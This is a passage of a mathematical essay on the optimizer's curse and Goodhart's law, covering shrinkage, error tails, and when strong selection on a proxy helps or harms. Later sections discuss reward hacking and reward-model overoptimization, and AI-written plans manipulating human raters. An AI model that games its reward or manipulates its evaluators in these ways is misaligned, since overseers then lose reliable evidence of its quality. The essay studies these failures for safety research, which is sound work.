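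Repeating the whole search doesn't work as a check. In one of Biau's examples, a researcher tries 2,981 analyses of an effect whose true size is zero. Each analysis has a standard error of 0.1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.35. That highest estimate varies by only about 0.03 from one study to the next, so another researcher who repeats the search on new data will probably report nearly the same number, though almost certainly from a different analysis.

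A second measurement also has to be free of the first one's systematic errors. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined a common way to evaluate decision rules, such as rules that assign refugees to cities. Researchers fit a model that predicts outcomes, choose the rule with the best predictions and then report the predicted gain. In a sample of 55 papers from the journal *Management Science*, all but two evaluated gains with a predictive model. Bastani and colleagues built a simulation in which no rule could beat random assignment, and this method still reported employment gains of around 60%. Training separate models on separate halves of the data doesn't reliably solve the problem, because both models can be biased in the same direction. (This doesn't mean that the published gains for refugees were false. After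 Bastani and colleagues shared their critique, one of the original teams established gains with a method that needs no such model.)

Remedies for noisy measurement have limited use against Goodhart's law. If a university uses citations as a proxy for good science, counting a scientist's citations again will give the same number with the same error. The university would need a different kind of evidence, such as a careful reading of the papers.

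### When shrinkage changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is the Bayesian correction that Demski and Garrabrant also suggest for regressional noise. As *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes them, one should rank the options by their posterior means, which are their average true values given the estimates and a prior distribution. If true values are normal with mean μ and variance τ², and the error is normal with variance s², the posterior mean is

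μ + (U − μ) · τ²/(τ² + s²).

This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score toward μ. With μ = 0 and τ² = 1, it gives u/(1 + s²), the straight line from the start of this section. Shrinkage removes the curse because the choice depends only on the estimates, and given the estimates, the chosen option's average V equals its posterior mean.

If all options have the same s², shrinkage preserves their order, so a decision-maker who shrinks the scores will choose the same option as before but expect less from it. If some scores are noisier than others, shrinkage pulls those down further, which can change the ranking.

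A comment on the same post illustrates this with boxes of coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Nine others have unreliable labels, each off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. The commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine, so the box labeled 60 was the wrong choice. Whether shrinkage avoids this mistake depends on the prior. If boxes hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the label of 60 shrinks to about 49, and the exact box ranks higher. If the standard deviation is 8 instead, the label shrinks only to about 52, and the unreliable box ranks higher. Even in the first case, the exact box has only about a 58% chance of holding more coins, according to a formula in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) for the probability that one option is truly better than another.

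One way to get the prior is empirical Bayes, which estimates it from the scores themselves. The variance of the scores is τ² + s², so if the noise variance s² is known, subtracting it gives τ². *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving prompts for language models, applies this kind of correction to its headline result, a measured gain of 29.4%. It describes that gain as optimistically biased, because each round promoted the candidate with the largest measured improvement and then counted that measurement as the true effect. The correction was substantial because the noise in these measurements was larger than the spread of true effects.

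Correcting for the winner's curse with a wrong prior can do more harm than the curse itself. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) finds that shrinkage works best when the prior is exactly right. When true effects are larger than the prior assumes, shrinkage performs worse and uncorrected estimates become more accurate.

*Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) notes that ranking by posterior means also makes units with noisy estimates less likely to rank near the top. For example, an excellent hospital with few patients may rank below a good one with many. This is the right choice on average, given the evidence, but it can be unfair to the small hospital.

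Picking the top scorer can be predictably wrong if reliability varies enough between options, according to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu cited in a comment on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, half of the options have no error, and the other half have normal errors with a variance of 9. Options that score 1.5 have an average V of 0.87, but options that score 4 have an average V of only 0.41, because nearly all of them come from the noisy half. Someone who knows which scores are noisy can divide those by ten, and will then prefer an exact score of 1 to a noisy score of 9. For someone who can't tell the two groups apart, the combined errors no longer follow a normal distribution, and the average V is no longer a straight-line function of the score.

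## How does the tail of an independent error decide what strong selection achieves?

When the error is not normal, the average V need not rise linearly with the score. At high scores, the shape of the error's tail can matter more than the error's size. Suppose V is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it averages 0 before selection, and we keep every option with U ≥ t. The table shows the average V among the kept options under three errors, each independent of V and with similar variance. The power-law error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1), the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the normal error is standard.

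| Threshold t | Power-law error | Exponential error | Normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.76 | above 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

A good option (V = +1) passes the threshold if its error is at least t − 1, while a bad one needs an error of at least t + 1. The ratio of these two probabilities is the number of good options kept for each bad one. With the normal error, this ratio is over 100 at t = 2 and grows without limit. With the exponential error, it is about 7.4 at every threshold from 1 upward. With the power law, it peaks at 27 at t = 2, where about half of the options survive, then falls to 1.8 at t = 10 and 1.06 at t = 100. It falls because an error large enough to carry a good option past a high threshold would usually carry a bad one past it too. At t = 100, only one in a million options survives, and the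 survivors are barely better than a random draw.

### When strong selection returns V to the baseline

Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proved a general version of the power-law result, which Kwa and colleagues restate as their Theorem 5. It has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. Formally, t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some power p greater than 1.

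As t grows, the average V among options with U ≥ t then approaches the baseline. (The proof also assumes that V has a probability density, which the authors suspect is unnecessary.)

The reason, as in the earlier example of two draws that add up to 20, is that with heavy tails one very large error is more likely than a moderately large error combined with a moderately large V. If the densities of V and X are proportional to exp(−v^c) and exp(−x^c) with c = 1/2, a split of 0 and 20 is about six times as likely as 10 and 10. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes the switch from light to heavy tails as a change in the lines of equal probability, which bulge outward when c is above 1 and inward when it is below 1. If V and X have identical heavy tails, a large total is about equally likely to come from either, but if X has the heavier tail, the total almost always comes from X.

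An option with goal value v passes the threshold with probability P(X ≥ t − v). Dividing by P(X ≥ t) gives Q(v), which measures how much selection favors that option over one with v = 0. If Q is close to 1 for nearly all options, selection barely changes the distribution of V. The proof splits the possible values of V into four regions, using a cutoff h(t) that grows slowly with t.

1. **V below −h(t).** Such options are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
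2. **V between −h(t) and h(t).** Nearly all options fall here. The tail of X is so flat near t that Q is close to 1 throughout. For the 1/x³ tail with t = 1,000 and h = 10, Q stays between 0.97 and 1.03.
3. **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** These options pass only if V and X are both fairly large. Because X is subexponential and V has a lighter tail, this is too rare to affect the average.
4. **V above t − h(t).** Here V is large enough to pass almost by itself. These options could raise the average a lot, but the last condition of the theorem makes them too rare to do so.

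Only the second region still matters as t grows, and there V has nearly the same distribution as before selection.

Statisticians have long studied similar mathematics to handle conflicting evidence. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews 50 years of this work. When a prior belief and an observation disagree strongly, models based on normal distributions typically produce a compromise between them, while heavy-tailed models typically favor one and increasingly reject the other as the conflict grows. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) gives conditions under which models with subexponential distributions automatically resolve the conflict in this second way.

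For a proxy, the base distribution of V is the prior and the score is the observation. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution and the error has a variance of 3. If the error is normal, options that score 10 have an average V of 2.5, and options that score 100 have an average V of 25. If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but a power-law tail, the averages are about 0.4 and 0.04. Statisticians value this behavior because it stops one wild observation from distorting their conclusions, but it also means that selecting options with extremely high scores barely raises the average V.

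### Two heavy tails

The condition on relative tails matters most when V is also heavy-tailed. Suppose P(V > v) falls like v^(−a) and P(X > x) like x^(−b). If a is smaller than b, V has the heavier tail, and a very high score almost always means a very high V. The theorem that V returns to the baseline applies only when a exceeds b by more than 1.

In between, most of the highest-scoring options have ordinary values of V, but the average V still rises without limit as the threshold increases. Take a = 3.5 and b = 3, with both variables starting at 1, so that V averages 1.4 before selection. At a threshold of 10,000, only about one surviving option in 100 scores high because of V, but V averages 14,000 among those options, which raises the overall average to about 140. Someone who keeps many options would benefit from this higher average, but a person who keeps only one would probably get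 an ordinary V.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze two power laws through the correlation between U and V among the top scorers. If V has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1. If the error has the heavier tail, the sign of the correlation under strong enough selection depends on the sign of a constant in their formula. They say this constant is always positive, and conclude that the correlation is negative and that further optimization would greatly damage the goal. But the constant is negative when a exceeds b by less than 1, so the correlation is positive in that range. This agrees with the example above, in which the average V keeps rising.

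### The exponential boundary

Kwa and colleagues also prove an opposite result, Theorem 6, for errors with very light tails. If V and X are again independent, V has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, then the average V among options with U > t rises without limit.

This is because, for any level c, an option with V below c needs an error at least 1 larger to pass the threshold than an option with V above c + 1 does. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so options with V below c make up a vanishing share of the options kept. This holds for every c, however rare the better options were at the start. According to *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the ratio can also compare errors that differ by a fixed amount other than 1, which allows for distributions whose tails fall in steps.

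The normal distribution satisfies this condition, but the exponential distribution does not. If X is exponential with rate λ, P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) equals e^(−λ) at every threshold. An option with goal value v below t passes with probability e^(−λ(t − v)), which is e^(−λt) times e^(λv). The threshold affects only the first factor, which is the same for all options. Once t exceeds the highest possible V, raising it discards good and bad options in equal proportion. The goal values of the remaining options then follow the base distribution of V reweighted by e^(λv), an exponential tilt applied directly to the goal.

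The plateau can be well above the baseline. In the opening example, the average V stays at 0.76 when the error has rate 1. It would stay at 0.96 with rate 2, which halves the size of the error. If V has a standard normal distribution and the error has rate 1, the average V levels off at one standard deviation above the baseline as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi overlook this case in their summary of earlier results. They list the outcome as benign whenever V and an independent X are both light-tailed, but a plateau below the maximum is weak Goodhart by their own definitions.

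El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze an exponential error with a goal V that is uniform between 0 and 1. Their formulas take the variance of V to be 1 instead of 1/12, so their constants need correcting. With the correct variance and an initial correlation of 0.9 between the proxy U and V, the average V levels off at 0.86 once selection keeps 14% of the options or fewer. The formulas as printed would give a plateau of 0.55, starting when selection keeps 75%.

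*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers all three outcomes in one theorem for a bounded goal and an independent error. The outcome depends on the slope of minus the logarithm of the error's density, which measures how quickly larger errors become rarer. For a normal error, this slope grows without limit and the average V approaches its maximum. For an exponential tail, the slope settles at λ and the average V reaches the plateau described above. For a power law, the slope falls to zero and the average V returns to the baseline.

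The slope also gives an approximation for finite thresholds. At a high threshold t, an error with tail x^(−b) acts much like an exponential error with rate b/t, so the average V exceeds the baseline by about b/t times the variance of V. For the opening example, this gives 0.30 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100, close to the exact values of 0.29 and 0.03.

### Turning points without heavy tails

Some light-tailed errors can also produce a turning point. Gui and colleagues show that V never falls as pressure increases if the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that the density has no dips and larger errors become rarer at a constant or increasing rate. Normal and exponential errors have this property, but all heavy-tailed errors and some light-tailed ones lack it. For any error that lacks it, there is a goal with only two possible values for which a higher score sometimes predicts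 a lower average V.

The earlier example of an error that is either +10 or −10 belongs to this group. If V has a standard normal distribution, the average V rises to 0.28 at a threshold of −9.7, because selection removes only options with an error of −10 and V below 0.3. A threshold of 0 removes all the options with an error of −10, including the best, and the average V falls back to about zero. Above 10, the average rises again and keeps rising. The first rise and fall alone would wrongly suggest that further selection is pointless.

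El-Mhamdi and Hoang report a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with a uniform goal and a lognormal error, with the second rise higher than the first. They warn that the calculations may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it must be temporary, because a lognormal error is subexponential and V therefore eventually returns to the baseline (Theorem 5).

### Why an independent error cannot make selection harmful

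An independent error cannot push the average V of the selected options below the baseline, however heavy its tail. Let w(v) = P(X ≥ t − v) be the chance that an option with goal value v passes the threshold. An option with a higher v needs a smaller error to pass, so w(v) never decreases as v rises, and selection gives better options at least as much weight as worse ones.

To make this precise, draw two options independently from the base distribution and call their goal values V and V′. The product

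(V − V′)(w(V) − w(V′))

is never negative, because whichever option has the higher goal value also has at least as high a chance of passing. The average of this product is 2(E[V·w(V)] − E[V]·E[w(V)]), so

E[V·w(V)]/E[w(V)] ≥ E[V].

The left side is the average V among the options kept, and the right side is the baseline. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a shorter argument. Among options with a particular error x, selection keeps those with V ≥ t − x, and removing the lowest values of V cannot lower the average V. This holds for every x, so it also holds overall.

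The proof applies at every threshold and needs only a finite mean for V. It also extends to best-of-n and exponential tilting (where the tilted distribution exists), because both multiply an option's probability by a factor that rises with U, and any such factor is equivalent to a mixture of thresholds. The proof depends crucially on the error being independent of V. If bad options have more variable errors than good ones, selection can push V below the baseline even when the error averages zero at every value of V.

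The guarantee applies to all options above a threshold taken together, not to the options at each individual score. In the opening example, the power-law error is always at least 1, so an option with V = +1 scores at least 2. An option that scores 1.9 must therefore be bad, even though 1.9 is above the average score of 1.5.

This limits what the "strong" law of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a negative correlation between U and V among the top scorers, can mean for independent errors. With a power-law error, the correlation turns negative because options that need a larger error to pass the threshold also exceed it by more on average. In the opening example at t = 10, the surviving good options score 14.5 on average, and the surviving bad options, which needed larger errors, score 15.5. Yet 65% of the survivors are good, and raising the threshold makes this share fall toward 50% but never below it.

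### How much pressure it takes

The theorems about limits do not establish when the decline begins. As a rule of thumb, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction ε of the options, where ε is the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. If the correlation between U and V is 0.9, this means keeping at least about half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 allows selecting only the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% would require 0.99995.

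This rule is very conservative in some cases. The table shows the average V for a goal distributed uniformly between 0 and 1 and an initial correlation of 0.9. The power-law density falls like x^(−3.5), as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plots.

| Options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
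| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Top one in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

With the power-law error, keeping roughly the top 10% works best, giving an average V of 0.90. Stopping at half, as the rule suggests, gives only 0.75. At the top 10%, the power-law error gives slightly better results than the other two because, for the same variance, it has more very small errors, along with a few enormous ones, and moderate selection benefits from the small errors. Good results under moderate selection are therefore weak evidence that the tail is light.

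The decline can also start much later. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with two power laws, ε is 1/256, but a strong effect appears only when selection keeps about one option in four million, a KL divergence of about 15 nats. The error has the heavier tail but a far smaller scale, with a minimum of about 0.02 compared with 1 for V. High scores therefore come mostly from V at first, and the average V climbs from 1.2 to about 9 before it declines. The error becomes the more likely source only at scores above about 14, which roughly one option in four million reaches. The start of the decline can't be predicted from ε alone, because it depends on where the error's tail overtakes that of V.

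Simulations of best-of-n also show a wide range of outcomes. Kwa and colleagues gave V twice the standard deviation of X, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, and ran 100 trials at each of several values of n up to 65,536. With a normal error, V rose throughout. In six cases with lognormal or Student's t errors, V usually peaked when n was between about 100 and 1,000, though in one case it peaked only near the end of the range. With a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, V never rose clearly above the baseline. The locations of the peaks are approximate because each setting had only 100 trials.

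Gui and colleagues ran a larger simulation, with 20,000 sets of candidates for each setting, a uniformly distributed goal and up to 512 draws. They used Student's t errors, whose tails become lighter as the degrees of freedom increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, V began to fall within 512 draws at all six correlations tested. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512.

Both kinds of error are formally heavy-tailed, so both must eventually return V to the baseline. But with ν degrees of freedom, the gain remaining after n draws shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At 512 draws, this factor is 0.08 for 2.5 degrees of freedom and 0.81 for 30. With 30 degrees of freedom, reaching 0.08 would take about 3 × 10³² draws. An error can therefore be heavy-tailed in theory but cause no problem at any selection pressure that someone could apply.

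*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* applies the theorems to using human ratings to choose among AI-written plans for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). If plan quality is light-tailed and the rating errors are heavy-tailed and independent, the strongest selection yields plans no better than random ones. The post therefore recommends evaluators with light-tailed errors. This is sound advice for very strong selection, but for someone choosing the best of ten plans, the typical size of the errors may matter more than their tail.

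A small number of extreme errors can remain hidden until selection is strong. Suppose the errors in the opening example are normal except for one option in 1,000, which has the power-law error. Keeping the top 1.1% gives an average V of 0.996, nearly the maximum, and keeping the top one in 1,400 still gives 0.99. At one in 39,000 the average is 0.82, and at one in 180,000 it is 0.48. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that if two proxies give the same average V at every rank except within the top fraction δ, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of V. If the proxies differ only in the top millionth, for example, their best-of-1,000 results differ by at most 0.1% of that range.

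## How can selection leave us worse off than not selecting?

Selection lowers the average V only if bad options pass the threshold more often than good ones. An independent error rules this out, because a better option always needs a smaller error to pass. An error that depends on V can reverse the order. Let w(v) be the chance that an option with goal value v passes. The average V among the options kept is then

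E[V] + Cov(V, w(V))/E[w(V)],

where the averages and the covariance refer to the base distribution. Selection therefore does harm exactly when V and the chance of passing are negatively correlated in the base distribution.

### An unbiased, light-tailed error that does harm

Suppose V has a standard normal distribution and the proxy measures it perfectly, except when V lies between −2 and −1. For those options, about 14% of the total, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An auditor might see this pattern if only weak companies kept messy accounts.

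This is a good proxy by the usual standards. It is unbiased at every goal value, and its correlation with V is 0.80. The error has a light tail and meets the tail condition that Kwa and colleagues need for V to rise without limit, so the only thing missing is independence between the error and V.

The table shows the average V as selection tightens, for this proxy and two others that also have a correlation of 0.80 with V. One is a mirror image of the first proxy, where the noisy scores belong to good options, those with V between 1 and 2. The other has an independent normal error.

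| Options kept | Noisy scores for bad options | Noisy scores for good options | Independent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 17% | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| Top 2.9% | 1.57 | 1.51 | 1.84 |
| Top 0.34% | 0.53 | 1.47 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.055% | −0.97 | 1.50 | 2.84 |

The four rows correspond to thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for the first proxy. At a threshold of 4, an accurately scored option passes only if its V is at least 4, which is true of one option in 32,000. An option with V = −1 passes if its error is at least 5, or 2.5 standard deviations, which is true of one such option in 160. The noisy options make up 9% of the survivors at a threshold of 1 and 94% at a threshold of 4.

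The average V drops below the baseline of 0 once selection keeps fewer than about one option in 500, a KL divergence of 6.2 nats. The harm is bounded, since the average reaches a low of about −1.26 and then settles at −1. It settles there because, among the noisy options, those with V = −1 need the smallest error to be selected.

The harm from stronger selection doesn't show up under moderate selection. Among the top 17%, the harmful proxy does slightly better than the one with independent errors, because most of its scores are exact.

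For selection to do harm, the errors of bad options must also have a thicker tail than V itself. If those errors had a standard deviation of 1 or less, very high scores would come mainly from options with a very high V, and the average V would rise without limit.

### Removing error can make the outcome worse

Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample in a footnote. V again has a standard normal distribution, but now the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that the average V goes to 0 as the threshold rises.

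The average V of the options that pass should approach 1 as the threshold rises. All the noisy options have equally variable errors, but an option with V = 1 can pass with an error 2 smaller than an option with V = −1 needs. In a normal tail, the relative advantage this gives the option with higher V grows without limit as the threshold rises, so the options that pass become concentrated just below V = 1. Convergence is slow. At a threshold of 10, which only about one option in 2.3 million passes, the average V is still 0.57.

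The correction doesn't affect the main point that the gain is bounded. If the same error applied to every option independently of V, stronger selection would raise the average V without limit. The counterexample only removes error from the best and worst options, which raises the correlation between U and V from 0.45 to 0.52. But error can now raise U only for mediocre options, so strong selection on this more accurate proxy gives a lower average V than equally strong selection on the less accurate one.

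As selection tightens, the average V rises to about 0.74 when the top 37% are kept, falls to about 0.31 at the top 3%, and then climbs slowly toward its limit of 1. It never drops below the baseline.

In research on organizations, *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Mens, 2017) describes a similar decline, using a simple model in which the average skill of those who survive selection may first rise and later fall.

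### Strong selection favors the thickest tail

These examples follow a general rule. After selection, the share of options with goal value v is proportional to the share before selection multiplied by

P(X ≥ t − v | V = v).

As the threshold t rises, this chance shrinks at different rates for different goal values v. It shrinks most slowly where the error's upper tail is thickest, so those goal values come to dominate, however rare they were at first. If the tail is equally thick over a range of goal values, as in the footnote's counterexample, the values in that range closest to the threshold come to dominate, provided the tail is light enough.

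El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this mechanism to prove that optimizing a proxy can do unbounded harm (Theorem 6). In their construction, V is never positive, and −V has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the baseline is −1. For each goal value v, the error takes a fixed negative value half of the time and otherwise follows a power law. The tail of this power law is slightly thicker for worse options. The chance of an error above x falls like 1/x⁴ when v = 0, like 1/x^3.1 when v = −9, and almost like 1/x³ when v is extremely low.

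The other constants give the error a mean of zero and the same variance, ε², at every goal value. A small enough ε makes the correlation between U and V as close to 1 as we like, but the average V still goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

The theorem proves that this can happen, but the harm in the example grows very slowly. The proof shows only that V falls at least in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. With ε = 1, the average V is about −2.4 at a threshold of 1,000, which only one option in 180 billion passes. Raising the threshold to a million lowers the average only to about −3.5. The harm in the earlier example with normal errors is bounded, but it occurs at a level of selection that someone could apply in practice.

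El-Mhamdi and Hoang also discuss the case in which V and X have long tails but U does not. Since X = U − V, a very large positive error then means a very low V. They suggest that the harm from optimizing U may depend mostly on whether V has a thicker lower or upper tail, though they call this speculative. A long lower tail in V makes failures worse but not more likely, because a large error doesn't by itself help an option pass. For example, an option with U = 1 and V = −1,000 has an error of 1,001, but it passes no more easily than any other option with U = 1.

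### Does a lighter error tail make things worse?

Majka and El-Mhamdi study a different kind of dependence and reach a surprising conclusion, that V falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. In their example, V has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its lowest possible value is 0. Given V = v, and with the error's minimum set to 1, the chance that the error exceeds x is

exp(−v(x^(b−1) − 1)).

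Options with a low V therefore tend to have large errors. Averaged over all options, the chance of an error above x is 1/x^(b−1). A larger b makes the tail lighter, but it is still heavy by the usual definition.

Multiplying V's base density, e^(−v), by the chance above gives a function proportional to exp(−v·x^(b−1)). Among options with an error above x, V therefore has an exponential distribution with mean 1/x^(b−1). At a very high threshold t, nearly all the options that pass do so because of a large error, and their average V is close to 1/t^(b−1). As t rises, this average approaches 0, the worst possible value, and does so faster when b is larger.

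That comparison uses the same threshold for both proxies, but the same threshold selects harder when the tail is lighter. At a threshold of 40, the average V is about 0.0006 with a tail of 1/x² (b = 3), where one option in 1,600 is kept, and 0.0000004 with a tail of 1/x⁴ (b = 5), where one in 2.6 million is kept. The fraction kept is also close to 1/t^(b−1), so for large t the average V is about equal to the fraction kept, whatever b is.

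Before the limit, the lighter tail does much better at the same fraction kept:

| Options kept | Average V, error tail 1/x² | Average V, error tail 1/x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Top 1% | 0.13 | 5.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.001 | 6.3 |
| One in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |

Selecting one option in 1,000 is still beneficial with the lighter-tailed proxy, but with the other proxy it has already lost almost all of V. The lighter-tailed proxy is the better choice at every level in the table. But selection on either proxy eventually brings V to its minimum, so the example still shows that dependence can turn a return to baseline into harm.

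### Why ordinary correlation misses the danger

The outcome in these examples depends on how V is distributed among the options with the largest errors. Statisticians call a relationship between the extremes of two quantities tail dependence. Ordinary correlation is a poor measure of tail dependence, because correlation summarizes the whole base distribution and extreme options are too rare to affect it much.

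The proxy with noisy scores for bad options and the one with noisy scores for good options have the same distribution of V, the same distribution of X and the same correlation between U and V. In both cases, X and V are uncorrelated because X averages zero at every value of V. The only difference is whether the large errors fall on bad options or good ones, so keeping the top 0.055% gives an average V of −0.97 in the first case and 1.50 in the second.

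The standard coefficient of tail dependence isn't enough either, at least when applied to U and V. It measures the share of options in the top fraction q by proxy value that are also in the top fraction q by goal value, as q shrinks to zero. For the top 0.055%, the share is about 25% with the independent error, 6% with noisy scores for bad options, and essentially zero with noisy scores for good options. The measure therefore rates the harmful proxy, with noisy scores for bad options, above the harmless one, with noisy scores for good options. As selection tightens, the share goes to zero for all three, even though V rises without limit in one case and ends below the baseline in another. It is more informative to look directly at which goal values accompany the largest errors.

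Researchers often estimate the ordinary correlation because it is easy to measure. For example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes how to calculate it from a batch of actions sampled from a reference policy, when the proxy and true rewards of each action are known. This calculation would give about 0.80 for any of the three proxies above.

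Plotting error against V in the same labeled data could sometimes reveal where the proxy is unreliable. In a random sample of 1,000 options, about 136 would have a V between −2 and −1, enough to show the danger there because it appears in the variance of the error. The plot would not show the danger in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's Theorem 6, where the error has the same mean and variance at every goal value and only its far tail differs. Detecting that difference would require sampling very large errors, which are rare in a random sample.

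El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. The proxy and the goal both measure user satisfaction, but the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 random settings of how strongly the system reacts to feedback, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy value had a goal value of 986, while the best available goal value was 56,539. They do not report the average goal value, so we can't tell whether selecting by the proxy was worse than choosing a setting at random. They conclude that a "mere correlation" between a measure and a goal is not a strong argument that maximizing the measure is safe.

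### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised the main objection to independence in a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* She argued that people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, but that elsewhere it may be unrelated to the goal or negatively correlated with it. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more artificial faces than human ones. An expert can normally judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy did not expect such errors to behave like independent noise.

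A simple model shows what follows if she is right. Suppose that for 99% of options, U equals V and both follow a standard normal distribution. The other 1% come from an unfamiliar domain, where U is unrelated to V and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. About one option in 320 then scores above 5, and almost all of these come from the unfamiliar domain. Because U is unrelated to V there, their average V is the same as the domain's overall average. Selection does harm if that average is below the baseline, and the scores contain no information about whether it is.

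Another commenter objected that independence is not a natural starting point, because the error X = U − V is calculated from the goal V. If the proxy U and the goal are unrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between X and V is −0.71. Assuming X is independent of V therefore means assuming that the proxy tracks the goal everywhere, apart from some noise.

In response to such criticism, the post's authors defended independence as a toy model. In their example, some features of a research plan raise its rating by making the plan better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. The two groups might be roughly independent. Very large errors would probably come from tricks, such as getting the rater to type an enormous number, and the authors expected these tricks to have little effect on V. This is plausible for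 some tricks, but Kosoy's example of manipulation suggests that others could be harmful in themselves.

The paper also explains that it leaves out unbounded harm because such harm cannot occur under independence and no simple alternative assumption came to mind. For bounded harm, a fairly simple assumption is enough, namely that scores are much noisier for bad options than for good ones.

Drake Thomas, one of the two authors, agreed that independence is a strong assumption but expected similar results under weaker ones. For example, it might be enough for the error to have a light tail at every goal value. Kwa and colleagues later published a counterexample showing that this is not enough, even if the error is also unbiased. They report that the intuitively obvious ways to weaken independence lead to false statements.

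Dependence between the error and the true reward may also explain an apparent conflict between Kwa and colleagues' theory and earlier experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing a small reward model eventually lowers the true reward. In the theory, a light-tailed error that is independent of the true reward should not cause such a decline. But Kwa and colleagues found that scores from the reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, although the result for one model on random text was ambiguous. They think the decline probably occurs because outputs with large errors also have features that are bad by the true standard, and they suggest designing reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences. However, they did not measure the dependence, and they acknowledge other explanations, including that the earlier reward models had heavy-tailed errors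 and the ones they examined did not.

The broadest criticism came from a commenter who asked what happens when both V and X have heavy tails. A co-author replied that, without independence, the result depends mostly on the value of the options with extremely large errors. The commenter concluded that the theory then predicts almost nothing and can be used to justify virtually any outcome.

Mathematically, this is close to correct. For any curve f, whether it rises, falls or does both, one can give U any distribution and set V = f(U), so that the average V at score u is f(u). Knowing the separate distributions of V and X doesn't determine the curve either, as the example with noisy scores for bad or good options shows.

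A weaker guarantee holds even if the error depends on V. The limit behind quantilization implies that the average V among the top fraction f of options is at least their average proxy value minus c/f, where c is the average size of the error in the base distribution. In the example with noisy scores for bad options, c is 0.22. The top 17% have an average proxy value of 1.57, so their average V must be at least 0.33. This rules out harm without any knowledge of how the error depends on V. For the top 2.9%, the same calculation guarantees only that the average V is above −5.

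## What in a task makes a proxy fail at the extreme?

The earlier examples of harmful selection assumed that the largest errors fell on bad options. Four models are attempts to explain why real tasks might have this pattern. They start from what people value, what an agent can do and what the proxy leaves out, and the failures they describe don't require measurement noise.

### An omitted attribute and a fixed budget

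*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which a person values. The goal V rises with each attribute, but a constraint, such as a limited budget, prevents them all from rising at once. The proxy U rises with some attributes and does not depend on at least one. An agent changes the world until U is as high as the constraint allows.

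For example, suppose a clinic divides its budget between short waits (a) and careful treatment (b), with a + b at most 4. For each attribute, zero is a minimal standard, and negative values fall below it. Let the goal be V = −2^(−a) − 2^(−b), so that each extra unit of an attribute halves the harm from a shortage of it. The proxy measures only waits, so U = a.

| Short waits (a) | Careful treatment (b) | V |
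|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 9 | −5 | −32.00 |

At first the clinic gains, because waits are terrible and treatment is better than it needs to be. The gains peak at a = 2, and beyond a = 4 the clinic is worse off than at the start. The agent has no reason to stop at either point, because cutting treatment frees money for shorter waits until treatment reaches its lowest possible level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the general result in their Theorem 1: if the state of the world converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum.

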